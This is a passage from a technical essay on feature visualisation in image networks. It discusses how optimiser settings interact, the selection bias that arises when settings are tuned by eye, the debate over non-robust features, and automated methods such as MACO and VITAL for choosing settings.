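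The order of tuning matters too. They chose the learning rate and step count at step 6 of their list, then changed the random transformations, several penalties and the gradient blur. Their appendix describes only one pass through the list, without another sweep of the rate after these changes. This kind of search, called coordinate descent, normally repeats the pass until no setting changes. For example, a total-variation penalty pushes the image towards smoothness at every step, so the best number of steps could well differ with the penalty on.

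A similar doubt applies to their finding that the starting image was essential. Every run that started from random noise ended in noise, but they made that comparison before tuning the learning rate and step count. The result would be stronger if noise had also failed across the whole grid of rates and step counts, especially because *Feature Visualization* starts from noise and gets clear images with far longer runs. That work visualises a different kind of network in a different image representation, so the starting image may still be essential for the image generator.

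They never set a default for the noise from step 4, because it helped some features and harmed others. Instead, they ran every later comparison both with and without it and reported the better picture for each feature.

### Why the settings can't be tuned separately

The learning rate, step count and momentum together determine how far the image can move from its starting point. Suppose that the gradient $g$ stays the same throughout. Without momentum, every step moves the image by $\eta g$, so $T$ steps move it by $\eta g T$. With momentum $\mu$, the running total after $t$ steps is $g(1-\mu^t)/(1-\mu)$. Adding up all the steps gives a total movement of

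$$\eta g \left[ \frac{T}{1-\mu} - \frac{\mu\,(1-\mu^T)}{(1-\mu)^2} \right]$$

The first term is the distance the image would cover if momentum were at full strength from the start. The second term subtracts the distance lost while momentum builds up.

Over 100 steps at a rate of 0.01, the image moves $1g$ without momentum and $9.1g$ with momentum of 0.9, about nine times as far. A run without momentum at a rate of 0.1 would reach $9.1g$ after 91 steps. The effect is smaller in a short run because momentum has less time to build up. Over 10 steps, momentum of 0.9 multiplies the distance by about four.

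Comparing images made with and without momentum at the same learning rate and step count therefore can't show whether momentum itself improves them. If the version with momentum looks oversaturated, the cause may be that it went nine times as far, and a lower learning rate might fix it. If it looks better, the version without momentum may just have needed more steps.

Adam behaves differently because its learning rate roughly sets the length of each step. When gradients are steady, the total distance is about the learning rate times the number of steps. Adam's built-in momentum doesn't lengthen the steps in this case, because it averages recent gradients instead of adding them up. A momentum decay rate of 0.9 mainly affects how quickly the direction can change.

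The table below gives the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps for all 16 of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's combinations. The product is 5 for their final recipe. The verdicts in the table are theirs, but they don't report the products. Where a cell has only a number, they gave no verdict in words.

| Learning rate | 100 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
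| 0.001 | 0.1: unconverged | 0.2: unconverged | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 10: coherent (channel 19) | 20 |
| 0.05 | 5: good (all four units) | 10: good (feature 15) | 50: over-optimised | 100: over-optimised |
| 0.1 | 10: good (channel 19) | 20 | 100: over-optimised | 200: over-optimised |

The product of learning rate and step count is 0.2 or less for the unconverged runs, between 5 and 10 for the good ones, and at least 50 for the over-optimised ones. The run of 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.01 is probably the most informative. It gave a coherent picture, while runs of the same length at 0.05 and 0.1 had artefacts, which suggests that a high step count isn't enough on its own to ruin an image. This run's product is 10, the same as for two other good runs. The result is fairly weak evidence that distance matters more than the step count, because it comes from one run for one channel, judged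 by eye.

The products also make sense given the range of the values that the optimiser adjusts, most of which lie between −3 and 3 in the compressed representation. A distance of 0.1 or 0.2 is 2 or 3% of that range, so the image can barely have changed. A distance of 5 can take a value across most of the range. At 50 or more, a value that kept moving in the same direction would end far outside the range that the image generator was trained to handle.

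If distance is what matters, the best learning rate depends on the step count. A researcher might settle on a rate of 0.05 for 100 steps or 0.0025 for 2,000 steps, and the two could produce much the same image. A learning rate reported without a step count is therefore incomplete information.

### Where this arithmetic breaks down

The recipe in *Feature Visualization* has a product of 128, well into the range that ruined the images in the 2026 sweep, but it gives some of the best-known images in the field. The main reason is probably that its optimiser adjusts different numbers. A change of 1 in a Fourier coefficient spreads over the whole image, and the loop scales it down if the frequency is high. In the compressed representation, a change of 1 affects one region, where it covers a sixth of the usual range. So the product can help to compare runs within one set-up, but not runs that use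 different representations.

The starting points also differ. An optimiser that starts from noise has to build all the structure in the image, whereas the image generator's starting picture already contains some.

Gradients also change at every step because of random shifts, rotations and any fresh noise. In the extreme case where a value's gradient has a random sign each time, the typical distance the value moves grows only with the square root of the number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.05, that gives about 0.5 after 100 steps instead of 5, and about 2.5 after 2,560 steps instead of 128. Real runs fall somewhere in between, so the learning rate times the step count is better read as a rough upper limit on the distance.

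The gradient turns faster for some units than for others. Geirhos and colleagues started from photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients over 512 steps for 84 units of an image classifier. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (the rank correlation between turning and interpretability was −0.36). The simple arithmetic should work best for these units.

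Two runs with the same product of learning rate and step count can still differ. A run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 can settle more precisely than one of 100 steps at 0.1, because its steps are a tenth of the size. It also samples ten times as many random transformations and, if the loop blurs the image after every step, blurs it ten times as often.

These interactions make it difficult to compare methods fairly. *Feature Visualization* reports that images made with its main improvement, the decorrelated basis, seemed much better and developed faster, but that truly fair comparisons are hard "because of hyperparameters". The same learning rate has different effects in the two bases, so using it in both would arguably favour one of them. Tuning the rate separately for each would be fairer, but someone would have to judge by eye when each version is at its best. The difference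 in that article was apparently large enough to be convincing anyway. For smaller differences, such as those between two momentum coefficients, I expect the choice of settings to matter at least as much as the method.

### Signs of too few steps and too many

When a run from random noise stops too early, the image is faint or still looks like noise, and a viewer may attribute this to the unit rather than the settings. Running the optimisation for longer usually shows which is the cause, because an unfinished image keeps gaining structure.

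A run from a meaningful starting image is harder to judge because the image looks like something from the beginning. Szokalski and Modrzejewski were aware of this, and wanted a starting image with some recognisable structure, but not so much that the optimisation would just reproduce it. For feature 27, turning the feature up to a strength of 1,000 gave a clear picture of flowers before any optimisation. Their recipe uses a strength of 500. The starting image comes from the same feature, so flowers in the final image are not suspicious. But a run that stopped much too early could also have shown flowers, and the viewer might have credited them to the optimisation.

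They also noticed that, at a low strength, the starting image for channel 5 seemed to contain a house. The same house appeared for unrelated channels when they used the same random seed, so it came from the seed, not the channel. Anyone can check for this by visualising a few unrelated units from the same seed and ignoring whatever the images have in common.

Too many steps can show up in different ways:

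- Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw high-frequency artefacts.
- Webb and colleagues describe images that look "blown out" and lose their subtle definition.
- Geirhos and colleagues saw oversaturated colours, while the content stayed much the same.

Oversaturation is the least harmful of these, because the viewer can still see what the image shows. High-frequency artefacts are worse, since they can hide or replace existing structure.

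An optimiser can run for too long, because more steps should bring it closer to the maximum, which is often an image that nobody can read. Stopping early keeps the image near its starting point and so acts as a regulariser, though papers usually list the step count as a technical detail. The 2026 sweep doesn't include activations, so it can't show whether the units were still responding more strongly as the images got worse.

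One step count rarely suits every unit. Webb and colleagues followed four channels from the same layer and found that some images developed faster than others, with structures seeming to form from the outside in. A fixed count can therefore leave one image unfinished and another oversaturated. An easy remedy is to save images during optimisation, as Geirhos and colleagues did for one unit after 1, 8, 32, 128 and 512 steps. Such a series shows whether later steps change the content or only the contrast, but someone still has to choose an image from it unless there is an automatic stopping rule.

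### Layer depth and the starting image

Findings from 2018 and 2022 suggest that the best settings also depend on how deep the unit is in the network. Webb and colleagues kept Adam's learning rate at 0.05 and found that deeper layers generally needed more steps for their visualisations to develop to a similar level. Badger varied the learning rate instead, using about 0.5 for the first layer of ResNet-50 and 0.001 for the last.

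One result calls for more optimisation in deep layers and the other for smaller steps, probably in large part because they used different optimisers. Badger used plain gradient descent, so the learning rate has to compensate for gradients that can differ greatly in size between layers. Adam does most of that compensation automatically, so a 500-fold range of learning rates is unlikely to carry over to it. Badger was also reconstructing photographs, not maximising a unit's activation, which is another reason not to copy the numbers.

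Badger's finding about how the learning rate interacts with blur is more transferable. The results were especially sensitive to the rate when the loop blurred the image at every step. Without blur, the exact rate mattered less, as long as it was small enough. This fits the earlier point that a blur of fixed strength matters more when the steps are small.

Badger's task is unusual in having a correct answer, the original photograph. The optimisation minimised the difference in outputs, but a smaller difference did not always mean a better picture. In an untrained ResNet-50, the difference kept shrinking while the reconstruction moved further from the photograph, because many different images produce nearly the same output. The learning rate that reduces the difference most could therefore still give a worse picture.

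The starting image affects how much a run changes it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the loop from a photograph, to show what a unit responds to in that photograph. If the photograph is already a near-perfect example for the unit, the optimisation hardly changes it. If the photograph is unrelated to the unit, the changes can be drastic: maximising the "school bus" output from a photograph of an iguana adds bus-like features that the network had not detected in the iguana. A learning rate and step count that are harmless for one photograph can therefore produce a misleading image from another.

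The method keeps the result close to the photograph by adding a penalty on how much the activations in a chosen layer change. Without the penalty, the image drifts far from the original, and if the penalty is too strong, the image doesn't change in any meaningful way. Early layers gave the best results. A penalty on the pixels allows only faint patterns across the whole image, while one on a very deep layer lets the optimiser add things that weren't in the photograph.

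*Feature Accentuation* also averages over 16 random transformations at every step. If their effects on the gradient are independent, this cuts the random part of the gradient to about a quarter of its size with one transformation. The image then moves more steadily, so 100 steps can take it further than 100 steps at the same learning rate with one transformation per step.

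## What does choosing by eye do to the evidence?

Choosing settings by eye makes a readable image weaker evidence about the unit it is supposed to explain. If researchers keep changing the settings until the images make sense, the images may make sense partly because of that search. Crook (2021) makes this argument most directly in *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, an essay on the website of the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems.

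### Crook's argument

Crook points out that feature visualisation involves two optimisations. The computer optimises the pixels, while the researchers adjust the regularisers, the objective and the other settings, keeping only the changes that make the images easier to understand. In practice, ease of understanding is a second objective, though nobody writes it down.

If the images had been unintelligible, the researchers would have kept adjusting the settings. Citing the intelligible images as confirmation that a network's units learn features people can understand, or that its hidden layers are interpretable, would therefore be circular.

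Crook compares choosing by eye to undisclosed analytic choices in psychology. A psychologist can decide which participants to exclude after seeing the data, and a slightly different rule may bring the p-value below the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the analogy, the network's properties are the data, the visualisation procedure is the statistical analysis, and the image is the result. The researcher's feeling that the image makes sense corresponds to the significance threshold.

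Psychologists now try to separate exploratory work, which looks for patterns and can change course, from confirmatory work, which fixes the hypothesis and the analysis before anyone sees the results. Both are legitimate, but only confirmatory work tests a hypothesis. Crook considers feature visualisation exploratory and defends it as a necessary first step, since it is hard to form clear hypotheses about a network that nobody understands. On this view, a tuned image shows the most intelligible part of what a unit does, which is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for everything the unit does.

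I think this is basically right, though the analogy is loose in one respect. An effect that a psychologist found by trying many analyses will often vanish in a new sample, but a network doesn't change between runs, so anyone with the same settings and random seed will get the same picture. Reproducing an image therefore doesn't protect against this bias. The closest equivalent to a new sample is a set of units that weren't used in the tuning.

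When settings are chosen by eye, failing to find a readable image of a unit is also more informative than finding one. If a wide search never produces a readable image, that is some evidence that the unit has no simple visual meaning, because the search was biased towards readable images.

### How large could the selection effect be?

The following numbers are invented, to show how the effect works. Suppose that a unit has no meaning that a person could state, but its image looks meaningful 5% of the time anyway. A researcher tries 16 settings and keeps the best image. If the 16 results are independent, the probability of at least one meaningful-looking image is

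$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

or 56%.

A unit that does have a clear meaning might give a readable image at 60% of settings. With one setting fixed in advance, a readable image is then 12 times as likely from this unit as from the meaningless one. With the best of 16 settings, the meaningful unit almost always gives a readable image and the meaningless one does so 56% of the time, so the ratio is only 1.8. If half of all units are meaningful, a readable image means a 92% chance that the unit is meaningful when the setting was fixed in advance, and 64% when it was the best of 16, even if the two images are identical.

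In practice, the attempts aren't independent, because neighbouring settings often give nearly the same picture, especially from the same random seed. So 16 attempts give fewer than 16 independent chances, which lowers the probability. If all 16 images were identical, it would be 5%. The 2026 sweep of learning rates and step counts had 16 combinations, but multiplying learning rate by step count gave only 10 different values. If only that product mattered, the probability would be about 40%.

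Other things raise the figure. A researcher who notices a hint of a face will move the settings towards it, so later attempts have more than a 5% chance of looking meaningful. Most projects also involve far more than 16 choices, counting regularisers, seeds and restarts. Nobody knows the true figure for any published image, partly because nobody has measured the 5%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running interpretability methods on a network with random weights, to see how often they produce an explanation when the network has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number.

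For feature visualisation, a fair version would repeat the whole search for settings on the random network, with as many attempts as the trained network got. Running only the final settings would leave out the selection effect. Twenty random networks would be enough for a basic test, because the trained network would have only a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of beating all of them by luck.

### Showing only the units that came out well

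Researchers also choose which units to show. If a layer had 500 meaningless channels and each had a 5% chance of giving a readable image, about 25 would give one even at a single fixed setting. A figure showing the best 12 would look convincing.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that inspecting visualisations invites cherry-picking, intentional or not. They compare this inspection to a Rorschach test, because researchers may find in the images whatever they already believed. They advise showing where an example falls in the overall distribution, and being more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels.

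Selection among units matters most when the question is how common something is. One such question is whether single neurons are more meaningful than random directions in a layer. *Feature Visualization* cites one group that found them about equally meaningful and another that found neurons interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues report that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. According to the caption, the random directions they show were "hand-picked for interpretability". The pictures therefore show that some random directions are interpretable, but readers can't use the pictures to check how common such directions are.

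The article at least discloses this in the caption, and its appendix shows every channel of the network. This removes the selection among channels, but the settings were still the ones its authors preferred.

### Do regularisers hide something real?

Much of the tuning is meant to remove high-frequency patterns. *Feature Visualization* calls these a kind of cheating that activates neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. Crook objects that nobody has conclusively shown this, and cites *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

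Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed training photographs so that a standard classifier assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen class. They relabelled each photograph with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The changes must therefore have contained information useful for classifying ordinary photographs.

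They call such patterns non-robust features because they help the classifier but small changes to the image can reverse them. Citing Olah and colleagues among others, they also conclude that the image priors used in visualisation hide features that are meaningful to the network. They argue that no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to humans as long as networks rely on non-robust features.

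Other researchers challenged or qualified the result:

- The small changes might have added faint traces of ordinary, visible features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues had a second experiment that controls for this. They replaced each class with another by a fixed rule, so that the visible features pointed to the wrong answer at test time. Accuracy fell to 43.7%, still far above chance.
- Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier and reflect nothing in the data. In their reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that such bugs exist and say that they never meant to claim otherwise.
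- Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a classifier can also learn from a completely mislabelled training set whose images nobody has altered, and argued that the original result is a case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues answer that those errors pass on real features too. If a model calls pictures with green backgrounds "frogs", a new model trained on its labels will learn to connect green with frogs.
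- Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful in other kinds of training, such as filling in missing parts of images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy they would have had with the full images. With non-robust features, this fell to 31% in the worst case. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work mainly for classifiers trained on labels.

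*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that exploit bugs. Few people now seem to dispute that both types exist.

The finding by Li and colleagues is a weak reason to hide these patterns in a visualisation. A visualisation is supposed to explain one particular network, and if that network relies on a shortcut, the explanation should include it.

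The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues provide little evidence about static in feature visualisations, because they used tiny changes to photographs and examined a classifier's final answers. An unregularised visualisation, by contrast, starts from noise, contains much stronger patterns, and often targets a hidden unit. Some of its static may reflect features that the network uses on photographs, and some may come from bugs, but nobody can tell how much of each by looking.

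An image that looks like static can even be the accurate one. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár of a neuron that responds to images of random noise. The optimal image for this neuron may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images it normally responds to, so a researcher who trusted the clean image would misunderstand the neuron.

Some regularisers have a justification besides making the images look better. Damping high frequencies counters the checkerboard patterns from strided and pooling layers, and random shifts reflect how objects appear in different positions in photographs. But these justifications don't determine how strong the regulariser should be. There may be a good reason to rotate the image slightly at each step, but researchers still choose between 5 and 15 degrees by eye.

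I would therefore treat a regularised image as evidence only of which of the patterns allowed by these restrictions excite the unit. The unit may also respond to patterns that the restrictions removed.

### Comparisons where only one side was tuned

Tuning one network's settings more than another's can make its visualisations look better, even when the two networks' units are equally easy to visualise. Suppose people rate the images, and ratings vary randomly between settings with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher keeps the best of 16 independent settings for one network but runs the other only once, without tuning, the first network's image will be rated about 1.8 points higher on average.

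A comparison between two networks can still be biased when both use the same settings, if someone chose those settings by looking at only one of the networks. Settings tuned on GoogLeNet, the classifier in *Feature Visualization*, work badly on some other networks. A reader might conclude that those networks have less interpretable units, when the networks only needed different settings.

Comparisons of new visualisation methods have the same problem, because the people who invent a method usually run them. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, argue that such comparisons are almost always exploratory. Inventors know their own method better and want it to succeed. They may also test it on the data they used to develop it, so the test partly measures how well they fitted the method to those data.

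In a survey of 115 articles from two biostatistics journals, 106 evaluated a method proposed in the same article. None described any of its research as exploratory or confirmatory. The share may be different for feature visualisation, but the same thing can easily happen when someone develops a regulariser while looking at certain units, then uses those units to show that it works.

A fairer comparison would give both sides the same number of tuning attempts, ideally made by someone with no stake in the result. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the settings separately for raw channels and sparse-autoencoder features, so uneven tuning is a less likely explanation for the difference they saw.

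### Turning a picture into a prediction

An image can suggest a hypothesis to test with other evidence. Leavitt and Morcos complain that researchers too often stop at the image. The claim that an optimal image has certain qualities is technically falsifiable but weak, because we learn little from it about how the network works.

They show how to strengthen a hypothesis in stages. They start with the claim that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague to test. They end with the prediction that switching off neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and that the more selective the neurons, the larger the drop should be. They also state a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, and say which result would support it.

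We can also make a testable prediction about the neuron that seemed to detect dog fur, for example, that it responds more to a furry cushion than to a smooth plastic dog. Saying only that its image looks like fur doesn't predict how it responds to other inputs.

Dataset examples, the photographs that activate a neuron, offer a partial check on its visualisations. Olah and colleagues used several diverse visualisations to form an expectation about a neuron, then compared it with these photographs. This works best if the researcher writes the description down before looking at the photographs. Someone who has already seen them may keep adjusting the settings until the visualisation matches, which makes the match weak evidence. Even when the description is written first, a match with the top photographs doesn't check the neuron's weaker responses.

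*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the standard of Leavitt and Morcos to newer methods, which intervene on a network's internal parts and observe what changes. It finds that these methods produce falsifiable hypotheses more often, but that many still do not meet the standard. A properly testable claim needs a stable unit, predictable effects from changing it, and clear criteria for success or failure, none of which a picture provides on its own.

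*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. That seems reasonable to me, but the requirements should apply once someone cites the images as evidence that a network is interpretable or that one method is better than another.

### What should researchers disclose?

The easiest improvement would be for researchers to report how many settings they tried and how they chose among them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks for the same kind of reporting in experiments with AI agents, where researchers often adjust the wording of a prompt before the main experiment. It notes that trying fifteen prompts isn't necessarily misconduct, but that readers need to know about it to interpret the result.

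Other practices would help with different parts of the problem:

| Practice | What readers could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the settings before visualising the units in the study | How the method performs without further selection of settings | Whether an unreadable image is due to the unit or to unsuitable settings |
| Draw units at random and show all of them | How often the method gives readable images | Whether the readable images are accurate |
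| Publish the full sweep grid | How much the content changes with the settings | What the researchers tried outside the grid |
| Give both sides of a comparison the same number of attempts | Whether a difference survives equal tuning | Whether the range of settings suited both sides equally well |

A full grid can also make an image more convincing. If the same flowers appear at most reasonable settings, the choice of a particular setting probably didn't create them, though a regulariser or starting image shared by all the runs still could have.

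Researchers can tune by eye and still fix the settings in advance. They could tune on 20 channels, freeze the settings, then draw 50 other channels at random and publish every image. If people who took no part in the tuning could read 30 of the 50, the estimated share of readable channels in the layer would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If every channel were meaningless and each image had a 5% chance of looking readable, researchers should expect only two or three readable images.

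This would test how often a method produces readable images, and would take little more work than current practice. Registering the plan publicly beforehand would make it harder to swap the 50 channels for a better-looking set, though the researchers would still need to disclose any pilot runs.

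## Can a rule or an automatic score choose the settings?

Fixing the settings in advance limits how much researchers can tune them to get a readable picture, but one set of values rarely suits every network. A rule can instead set some values separately for each unit without anyone looking at the images, and an automatic score can rank the results. However, rules and scores use a stand-in, such as the unit's activation or the image's resemblance to photographs, rather than what researchers want to know.

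### A rule for the step count and the diversity weight

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) describe an unusually complete rule in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They were comparing how well people can interpret the units of nine vision networks, so they needed visualisations that didn't favour any one network. The usual settings, tuned on GoogLeNet, were unsuitable because the best settings depended on the network and on the unit's position in it. In extreme cases, the best settings differed between two units of the same layer.

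The rule covers the number of steps and the weight of the diversity term, which pushes the images in a batch to differ. These two settings need to be chosen together, because a heavier diversity term hinders the optimisation.

The loop runs for at least 2,500 steps and records the size of the gradient. It averages these sizes over a long sliding window and stops once the latest window's average is higher than the previous one's. Gradients shrink near a maximum, but random transformations keep them from reaching zero, so a gradient that has stopped shrinking is a reasonable sign that little progress remains. This rule is from the appendix, but the main text describes stopping at a relative activation value, so anyone repeating the work has to decide which to follow.

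The diversity weight comes from a search:

1. Run the dataset through the network and record the highest activation that any photograph produces.
2. Make a batch of images without the diversity term, and check that they activate the unit more strongly than that.
3. Try diversity weights of 1, 10, 100 and so on, until the images no longer activate the unit as strongly as the best photograph.
4. Take six steps of binary search between the last weight that worked and the first that failed.
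5. Keep the images from the largest weight that worked.

Suppose the images pass the test up to a weight of 37. The search tries 1 and 10, which pass, and 100, which fails. It then tries 55, 32.5, 43.8, 38.1, 35.3 and 36.7, and keeps 36.7.

Each batch takes 2 to 90 minutes on one graphics processor, depending mostly on how many channels the layer has. The example needs ten batches, so it would take between 20 minutes and 15 hours. For most of the networks, 100 units took about 12 hours on 25 processors, or about three processor-hours per unit.

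The rule guarantees that the images activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph, so it makes different units' images comparable in activation, though not in meaning. Suppose that without the diversity term, one unit's images reach three times the activation of its best photograph and another's reach 1.1 times. The rule lets the diversity term reduce the first unit's activation by two thirds, but the second's by only 9%. If the first unit's high activation comes from adversarial patterns, the rule will add variety to its images that has little to do with the unit. The stray eyes in *Feature Visualization* show that even a moderate diversity term can do this.

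The evidence that fixed settings fail also depends on people judging pictures, even though the rule that replaces those settings doesn't. Zimmermann and colleagues write that the "optimal" settings vary between units, and a footnote explains that the first authors judged what was optimal.

The rule didn't help with vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and relate the patches to each other. The standard method gave incoherent images. A published alternative gave intelligible ones, but only because one of its steps added large-scale noise, which amounted to a random search for activating images. The team left transformers out of this part of the study.

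The rule also leaves the other settings unchanged, and researchers still commonly set penalty weights by hand. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) gives two penalties the same fixed weight, 0.0001, to promote dark backgrounds. It also optimises a smooth approximation of the feature, because the real feature has an on-off gate that passes back no gradient. In such a case, an activation rule should use the activation measured with the real gate, since an image could activate the approximation but not the feature itself.

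### MACO fixes the frequencies

Another approach removes settings by building their purpose into the method. Fel and colleagues introduced MACO, which replaces the frequency penalty and its weight with a fixed constraint. They had compared the average Fourier spectrum of visualisations from a vision transformer with that of photographs. The visualisations had far more energy in high frequencies, even though the older Fourier method is meant to damp them. The problem didn't appear with older networks such as VGG.

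MACO sets the strength, or magnitude, $r$ of every wave to its average over a set of photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\, a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\, e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big], \qquad r = \text{average of } |\mathcal{F}(x)| \text{ over photographs } x$$

Here $\tau$ is a random transformation that, at every step, adds a little noise to the image, cuts out a crop covering about a quarter of it on average, and enlarges the crop to full size. The published recipe uses 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0. Because a phase is an angle, a steady gradient at that rate would turn it through a full circle in about six steps, so the learning rate times the number of steps no longer indicates how far the image has moved.

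MACO has no penalty weight $\lambda$ or frequency scaling to choose. The researcher still has to choose the learning rate, step count, noise level and crop size, as well as the photographs that supply the magnitudes. Some of these choices matter more than the constraint. In one test, switching from the Fourier method to MACO improved the realism score (FID) by 48 points, while removing the random crops made it worse by 91.

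The crops may also explain a common complaint about MACO, that its images repeat the same motif. If each crop covers only a quarter of the image, repeating the motif in every quarter is the most reliable way to keep the unit's activation high.

MACO fixes magnitudes and not phases because experiments on human vision found that people are more sensitive to changes in phase. That is a good reason to expect readable images, but it doesn't show whether the network relies more on magnitude or phase. For a unit that responds to a fine, regular grating, the ideal image has nearly all its energy at one frequency, but MACO gives that frequency only the share it has in an average photograph and has to put the rest at other frequencies.

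The constraint also doesn't make an image natural, because it guarantees only a natural amount of fine detail, whatever that detail depicts. For example, combining a photograph's magnitudes with random phases gives something like a picture of clouds. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* therefore overstates the constraint's effect when it adopts MACO on the grounds that it keeps the image "within the natural image distribution".

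### VITAL matches the statistics of photographs

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, matches the activations of real images instead of maximising the unit's activation. It records the values that 50 reference photographs or patches produce in each channel at several layers, then adjusts a synthetic image until it produces a similar spread of values in each channel.

VITAL compares two spreads by sorting them. For example, a channel might have four positions, where the synthetic image currently produces the values 3, 0, 1 and 2, while the values from the reference images, once sorted and averaged, are 0, 0, 1 and 5. VITAL assigns the largest reference value to the position with the largest current value, the second largest to the second largest, and so on, so the targets are 5, 0, 0 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference, here $(4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5$. The optimiser changes the image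 to reduce this loss, summed over all channels and layers.

This discourages repetition, since a dog photograph strongly activates an eye channel in only a couple of places, and an image covered in eyes would have too many high values. But sorting discards the positions, so the loss doesn't measure whether the eyes are in the right place. This fits the failures the paper reports, which include an ambulance and a Persian cat with unrealistic structure.

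For hidden neurons, VITAL also uses the relevance weighting that left only the cap of the agaric. The weighting can keep grass out of the image for a neuron that responds to animals' ears, but the image then depends on a second interpretability method, whose estimates may be wrong.

VITAL also requires researchers to choose settings, though some of these choices have moved from the optimiser to the loss and the reference images. It weights the loss at each layer. Most of these weights are 1, but the weight is 100 for the last block of one network, 0.1 for the last block of another, and 10 for the first block of a third. The penalties on total variation and pixel size also have weights.

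### Do the images resemble photographs?

Fel and colleagues propose two scores of realism. The first, FID, passes the synthetic images and a set of photographs through a recognition network, and records many features of each image. It summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features, then computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

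which is zero if the summaries are identical. FID describes a whole set, so it can't pick the better of two images of one unit.

Their second score, plausibility, does apply to single images. It measures how far an image is from the nearest photographs of its class, using the intermediate layers of the network under study. Lower values are better for both scores. They also tested transferability, which is how often six other classifiers recognised the intended class. They used 500 images per method and network.

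| Score | FlexiViT (MACO / Fourier) | ViT (MACO / Fourier) | ResNetV2 (MACO / Fourier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 231 / 250 | 242 / 258 | 313 / 318 |
| Plausibility distance | 1,473 / 1,815 | 1,097 / 1,817 | 1,248 / 1,837 |
| Recognised by other classifiers, average of six | 81% / 40% | 64% / 40% | 91% / 38% |

MACO scores better in every comparison, but the margin depends on the metric. On ResNetV2, MACO's FID is less than 2% lower, while the other classifiers recognise more than twice as many of its images. FID and transferability also rank the three networks differently. MACO's images of ResNetV2 have the worst FID but the best recognition rate.

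A researcher couldn't use a fixed threshold, such as "below 1,000", to accept an image, because the absolute values vary between tests. In a separate test on FlexiViT, the same paper reports a plausibility distance of 572 for MACO, compared with 1,473 in the first test. The ranking of the two methods is the same in both tests.

Even the ranking of methods can depend on which network supplies the features. Görgün and colleagues computed FID twice for each network they visualised, with features from two different networks. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the Fourier method scores slightly better than MACO when the features come from ConvNeXt itself (60 against 63), but MACO does much better when they come from ResNet-50 (370 against 454). The same reversal occurs for one of their transformers. Using the visualised network's own features seems closer to the purpose of a visualisation,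 but the scores of different networks then can't be compared.

Tuning settings to lower FID or the plausibility distance makes the images more like photographs, and minimising the plausibility distance would eventually produce a copy of a photograph.

### Do other networks recognise the images?

A score based on whether other classifiers recognise the image is harder to raise with adversarial noise, because noise that exploits one network often fails on another. But it favours features that networks share. If a network has a shortcut that others lack, an accurate picture of that shortcut will score badly. Choosing settings by this score will therefore tend to hide the shortcut, which an audit of the network should find. Classifiers trained on the same photographs can also share a shortcut, and in that case a high score doesn't show that the image makes sense to people.

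The results from different teams are also hard to reconcile. The six outside classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images that Fel and colleagues made from ResNetV2. When Görgün and colleagues ran MACO on ResNet-50 with the recommended noise and crops, even ResNet-50 itself recognised only 29% of the resulting images. The networks, image sizes and software differed, so this isn't a failed replication. But the gap is large for a method that was supposed to need less tuning, and such gaps are to be expected when one team knows a method better than the other.

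Testing an image on the network it came from is the weakest version of this check, because the optimiser has usually maximised that same output. Plug-In Inversion, another method for visualising classes, scores 100% on this test with ConvNeXt, but CLIP recognises only 2% of the same images. The low rates for MACO and the Fourier method on ResNet-50 are still informative, because a run that doesn't achieve its own objective has a problem.

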